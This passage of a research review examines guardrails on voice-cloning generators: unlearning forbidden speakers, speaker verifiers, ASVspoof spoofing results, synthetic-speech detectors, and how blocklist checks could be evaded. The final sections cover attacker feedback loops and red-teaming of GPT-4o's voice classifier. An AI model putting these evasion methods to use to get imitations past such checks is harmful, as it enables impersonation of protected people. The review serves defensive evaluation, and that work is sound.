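Instead of checking the output, a developer can try to change the generator so that it can't produce a forbidden voice. Researchers call this speaker identity unlearning. It is difficult because modern generators can clone voices that weren't in their training data. Even if a developer deleted a person's recordings from that data, a user could still clone the person's voice from a new three-second clip.

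*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes itself as the first study of this problem for generators that clone a voice from a short clip. Its method retrains a version of Meta's Voicebox speech generator to forget particular speakers while still copying everyone else. When a user supplies a clip of a forgotten speaker, the model should still say the words clearly, but in a different voice.

The study also introduces spk-ZRF, a measure that gives a better score when the voices produced from forbidden clips are more random. Randomness helps because a model that always used the same substitute voice would reveal which speakers it had learned to forget. The measure also makes it harder to mistake a slight move away from the forbidden voice for success.

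Retraining the model every time someone opts out would be expensive for a service with many such requests. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) proposes TruS, a method that leaves the trained model unchanged. As the model generates speech, TruS adjusts the internal signals that carry a protected speaker's identity and tries to preserve others, such as those for emotion and rhythm. The researchers report that it prevented the generator from producing protected voices, including those of people not in the training data. This makes it more practical than retraining for a public opt-out list.

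Unlearning could reduce the number of forbidden clips that reach a blocklist check. It would do little about an assistant that slips into the user's voice, because the user is unlikely to be on the list of voices to forget. It may also fail to prevent soundalikes, because a voice created from a written description, or cloned from someone else who sounds similar, may not trigger the adjustment made for a forgotten voice.

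Testing whether unlearning has worked also means deciding whose voice is in the output, which researchers usually do with speaker embeddings. A low match score could mean that the generator has stopped copying the person, or that the clone still sounds like the person to listeners but has moved away from real speech in the embedding. If a company used the same embedding model to develop the unlearning method, test it and run the blocklist, one blind spot could affect all three. A claim that unlearning worked would be much more convincing if it were tested with an independent embedding model, synthetic references and people who know the protected voice.

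## How well do verifiers withstand spoofing and deliberate evasion?

Most research on attacks against speaker verification is about spoofing, in which someone presents synthetic, converted or replayed speech to a verifier as the genuine speaker's. A bank's verifier fails if it accepts a voice clone as the customer, but a blocklist check is supposed to match the clone to the person it copies. If a spoofing study finds that verifiers often accept clones, that can therefore be evidence that a blocklist would catch them.

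| Where the verifier is used | The clone matches the person it copies | The clone does not match that person |
|---|---|---|
| Bank login | an impostor gets in | the bank turns the impostor away |
| Consent check | someone else gives permission for the voice | the service refuses to clone the voice |
| Blocklist check | the guardrail stops the imitation | a miss: the imitation gets through |
| Allowlist check, when the clone is the approved voice | the guardrail passes permitted speech | a false alarm: the guardrail blocks permitted speech |

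Of the three guardrail checks, only the consent check has the same problem as a bank verifying a customer by voice, because it should accept a real person and nobody else. Evading a blocklist is the reverse of spoofing, because the clip must sound like the protected person to listeners without matching that person in the verifier. To get a forbidden voice past an allowlist, a clip must sound like that voice to listeners but match an allowed voice in the verifier, which spoofing studies rarely test.

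### Clones often match the people they copy

The main public tests of spoofing are the ASVspoof challenges, which began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes the recordings for the latest edition, held in 2024. Earlier editions mostly used studio recordings of about 100 people. This one uses audiobook readings by about 2,000 volunteers, who recorded themselves at home or at work on their own equipment.

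Specialists in speech generation then produced spoofed versions of these voices with 32 different methods. The training, development and final test sets use different speakers and methods, so the final test measures performance on unfamiliar attacks. It contains about 542,000 spoofed clips made with 16 methods. Seven of those methods also alter the audio to mislead the verifier, a synthetic-speech detector or both.

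Wang and colleagues tested an ECAPA-TDNN verifier on these clips. Its EER rose from 5.22% with human impostors to 32.11% when spoofed clips replaced them, and 14 of the 16 methods gave an EER above 20%.

These higher figures measure how well the verifier separates spoofed clips from genuine recordings of the same person. An EER of 50% would mean that the two score alike, which is the worst result for a bank and the best for a blocklist. But the EER doesn't give the share of clones that match at an ordinary threshold. We can estimate this share roughly by assuming that genuine and spoofed scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the operator keeps the threshold from the test with human impostors.

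| Spoofed clips | EER against genuine recordings | Estimated share that match |
|---|---|---|
| Least effective method | 9.96% | 17% |
| All 16 methods together | 32.11% | 76% |
| Most effective method | 49.80% | 95% |

On these estimates, a bank would let in about three-quarters of the clones, and a blocklist would catch about the same share. The blocklist would also wrongly match about 5% of unrelated voices to each protected person, which is far too many for a long list.

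The deliberate alterations explain little of the overall result, since the nine methods without them had an average EER of about 30%. Alterations aimed at the verifier still raised its EER in every comparison Wang and colleagues report. They make a clip match its target better, so they threaten a consent check, but someone evading a blocklist wants a worse match.

The verifier scored some clones as barely resembling their targets. For three of the eight methods in the development set, the EER was between 1.5% and 2.1%, close to the 1.88% for human impostors. A bank could ignore these attacks, but a blocklist would miss most of the clips. How much that matters depends on whether people would recognise the voices. Wang and colleagues didn't test this because listening tests on this scale cost too much. They used an automatic estimate of sound quality instead, which doesn't measure whose voice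 a listener hears. Tang and Groh found that listeners' judgments of clones often differ from match scores.

### What a synthetic-speech detector adds

A bank can add a detector of synthetic speech and accept a caller only if the voice belongs to the customer and a human is speaking. This system can make three kinds of mistake, but the ordinary detection cost covers only two.

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, an earlier summary of the same challenge, used the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF):

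a-DCF = 1.58 × P_miss + 0.16 × P_impostor + 0.84 × P_spoof

P_miss is the share of genuine speakers the system rejects, P_impostor is the share of human impostors it accepts, and P_spoof is the share of spoofed clips it accepts. The weights are based on the assumptions that about 94% of attempts are genuine, 1% come from human impostors and 5% are spoofed, and that accepting an impostor or a spoofed clip is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker. A system that accepts everyone scores 1.

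Suppose a bank's verifier rejects 5% of genuine speakers and accepts 2% of human impostors and 60% of clones, giving an a-DCF of about 0.59. The bank then adds a detector that stops 90% of the accepted clones but rejects another 3% of genuine speakers. The a-DCF falls to about 0.18, because the clones stopped outweigh the extra customers turned away.

"Architecture-agnostic" means that the formula depends only on the final decision, whether it comes from one model or several. The older tandem detection cost (t-DCF) applies when the detector and the verifier are separate. The organisers pair every team's detector with the same verifier, so any difference in cost comes from the detectors. The tandem equal error rate is measured with both thresholds set so that all three error rates are equal, and it requires no assumptions about costs.

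The challenge had closed rules, which let teams train only on specified data, and open rules, which also allowed outside data and large pre-trained speech models.

| System | Lowest a-DCF |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 0.687 |
| Verifier with the organisers' detector | 0.681 |
| Best entry, closed rules | 0.281 |
| Best entry, open rules | 0.076 |

Adding the organisers' detector to the verifier barely helped, although its design had done well in earlier editions. The best open entry had a cost about 89% lower than that of the verifier alone. This is a large improvement for a bank, though each figure uses the threshold that gave the best result in hindsight.

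A guardrail operator can't read this ranking the same way. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the results, specifies that a system should accept only genuine recordings of the right speaker. A system that did this perfectly would reject all generated speech, so an allowlist check would block every answer. A blocklist check would let every imitation through, because the system would never match a clone to the person it copies.

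A guardrail needs a verifier that gives a good clone a high score, so an operator who chose one for its low a-DCF could make a blocklist worse. The risk is greatest with a model that combines identity and authenticity in a single score, because a low score could mean either a different person or a synthetic voice.

### Detectors do worse on unfamiliar generators

Detectors have improved quickly on ASVspoof 5. The best open entry in the 2024 challenge had an EER of 2.59% at separating real from spoofed speech. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports 0.14% for a commercial detector, which caught at least 99.9% of clips from 15 of the 16 spoofing methods. The company did not have to follow the challenge's rules on training data, so the gap may reflect different data as well as a better model.

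Low error rates on one collection often don't carry over to another. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector with an EER of 0.03% on SpoofCeleb, a collection based on celebrity recordings, and 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. Within ASVspoof 5, its EER ranged from 0.48% for the spoofing method easiest to detect to 7.74% for the hardest.

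In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested four of the top five open entries on a sample from ASVspoof 5 and on five other collections. The four detectors had EERs between 3.3% and 4.3% on the ASVspoof 5 sample and between 6.9% and 26.6% on the other collections, where 19 of the 20 results were above 10%. Better generators can't be the only reason for the increase, because one of the collections dates from 2015. The detectors seem to have learned features specific to their training data.

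Training on more collections helped only partly. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. The best combination still gave an overall EER of 12.65%.

The WildSpoof 2026 challenge, which scored combined systems by a-DCF (lower is better), had a similar result. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists three teams, whose order on SpoofCeleb was exactly reversed on ASVspoof 5. The paper's own system, trained partly on SpoofCeleb, had the lowest a-DCF on SpoofCeleb, at 0.046, and by far the highest on ASVspoof 5, at 0.409. The other two teams scored 0.042 and 0.027 on ASVspoof 5. Without details of their training data, it isn't clear whether their systems generalise better or were trained on material more like ASVspoof 5.

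Detection accuracy also depends on the generator. *RVCBench* tests nine detectors on clones from 18 openly available systems. The detectors' median EER was 0.67% for the system that was easiest to detect and 41.33%, not much better than guessing, for the hardest.

Some detectors rely on clues unrelated to how a machine produces speech. In the 2019 ASVspoof data, genuine recordings had longer silences at the start and end than spoofed ones. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained small classifiers on the 12 layers of a speech encoder, then removed these silences from the test recordings only. The EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 adjusted the clips to remove most of the difference in silence length, so its results should be less affected.

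Even an accurate detector can fail at a threshold set in advance. The best open entry had an EER of 2.59%, but it accepted every spoofed clip at the threshold implied by the challenge's error penalties. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, and the threshold was meant for a different scale. The challenge didn't require teams to calibrate their scores, and Wang and colleagues found that converting the scores in a simple way solved most of the problem. A deployed product with the same mismatch would likewise stop no spoofed clips.

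### A detector cannot police a generator on its own

Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech couldn't separate permitted from forbidden clips in a generator's output, since all of them are synthetic. An imperfect detector would distinguish between clips, but only by how artificial they sound. If an operator blocked the most artificial ones, the most convincing imitations would be the most likely to get through.

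Spoofing detectors are useful when a service expects users to submit real speech. In a consent check, asking the speaker to read a new sentence prevents someone from replaying an old recording, but a voice clone can read the new sentence too. The service therefore also needs to tell whether a person is speaking, and the ASVspoof results apply fairly directly to that task. Its detector would receive audio from generators released after it was trained, so error rates on unfamiliar datasets are a better guide to its performance than the best results on ASVspoof 5.

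A detector would also reject some genuine applicants. Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress sound, can leave traces in real speech like those in synthetic speech. Neural noise-removal software may do the same. As these tools spread through phones and calling apps, a detector could flag more real customers as synthetic. A service that offers another way to prove consent would limit the harm from both kinds of error.

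### Evidence on evasion is mostly indirect

To show that someone has evaded a blocklist, a study would need to find that a clip gets a low match score and that listeners still recognise the protected person in it. Research on hiding a speaker's identity usually has a different aim. In the VoicePrivacy challenges, teams alter recordings to conceal who is speaking while keeping the words intelligible, and the organisers use a verifier's error rate to measure success. A high error rate means the verifier could no longer link the altered speech to the speaker. If listeners can't recognise the speaker either, it doesn't matter to them that a blocklist lets the clip through.

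Protective perturbations are small changes that people make to their own recordings before publishing them, so that a cloning system copies the voice badly. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) describes a method designed to keep these changes hard to hear. The aim is for a verifier to reject the clone when comparing it with a real recording of the victim.

Xu tested the method on 500 recordings from 100 speakers, with four cloning systems and three verifiers, including ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet. It protected speakers at least as well as two established methods, with better sound quality in the published recordings, and was up to 45 times faster.

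*RVCBench*, a broader comparison, found that several ways of protecting recordings lowered the similarity between clones and the original speakers, although the effect varied between cloning systems. Running a standard noise remover on the protected recordings before cloning usually failed to restore the lost similarity.

Both studies show that changes people barely notice can greatly affect how a model represents a voice. Verifiers use similar models, so this is a reason for caution. However, the small change is in the recording given to the cloning system, and the cloned voice may have changed a great deal. If the clone no longer sounds like the person, a low match score is correct. The studies therefore don't establish that a recognisable imitation can go undetected by a verifier.

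Studies that test attacks more directly have found that deliberate changes to audio can mislead speech models while people notice little or nothing. Accidental changes can matter too. In experiments by Carbonneau and colleagues, a slight loss of high frequencies was enough to shift resemblyzer's scores.

Protective perturbations could also weaken a blocklist. If a singer publishes only protected recordings and the operator uses them as references, the stored voiceprint may be slightly wrong, and a clone made from older, unprotected recordings could score lower than it should. This would depend on how much a perturbation designed for one model affects another. The operator can avoid the problem by asking the singer for unaltered recordings.

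### What can an attacker reach?

Attack studies usually let the attacker control the audio that the verifier receives. A user of a hosted service supplies only text, and perhaps a reference clip or a style instruction. The company's generator produces the audio, and the guardrail checks it before the user gets a copy, so results from attacks that depend on precise changes to the finished audio don't carry over directly.

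Users can still influence the output indirectly, since the text, the style and the reference clip all affect how the voice sounds, and they can try many times. Random testing doesn't measure this risk well, because a determined user would look for unusual requests that the guardrail misses. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) propose a way to sample a generator's output and calculate an upper limit on how often a detector will mistake it for human speech. An operator could calculate a similar limit for a guardrail's misses, but it would apply only to requests like those in the sample.

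Feedback makes evasion easier. While preparing ASVspoof 5, the organisers let contributors test their spoofed speech against stand-in verifiers and detectors over several rounds. According to Wang and colleagues, three of the five contributors raised the error rates this way, though few used the option much because of the effort involved. A hosted service can give attackers much less feedback by keeping match scores private, limiting repeated attempts and reviewing accounts that trigger many alarms.

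Once a user has a permitted clip, the guardrail can't stop them from editing it or converting it to another voice with a different tool. Only a later check, such as YouTube's search of uploaded videos, could catch the result. That check must also handle ordinary compression. In the ASVspoof 5 test with human impostors, the verifier's EER rose from 2.20% on uncompressed recordings to 6.00% on compressed ones.

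People who run an open-weight generator on their own computers can leave out the check. All 18 cloning systems in RVCBench are openly available, so a company's guardrail can stop its own product from imitating a singer but can't stop someone from using another system to do it. This limitation hardly matters for an assistant that should keep to one voice, because the aim is to control the assistant's own answers.

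None of these studies tests direct attacks on a guardrail for a generator's output. The closest public evidence comes from OpenAI, which reused some of its red teamers' recordings to test the GPT-4o classifier. Scoring existing recordings doesn't measure how well the classifier would perform against people who adapt after each failed attempt. The red teaming of GPT-Live doesn't measure this either, because it took place without output classifiers.
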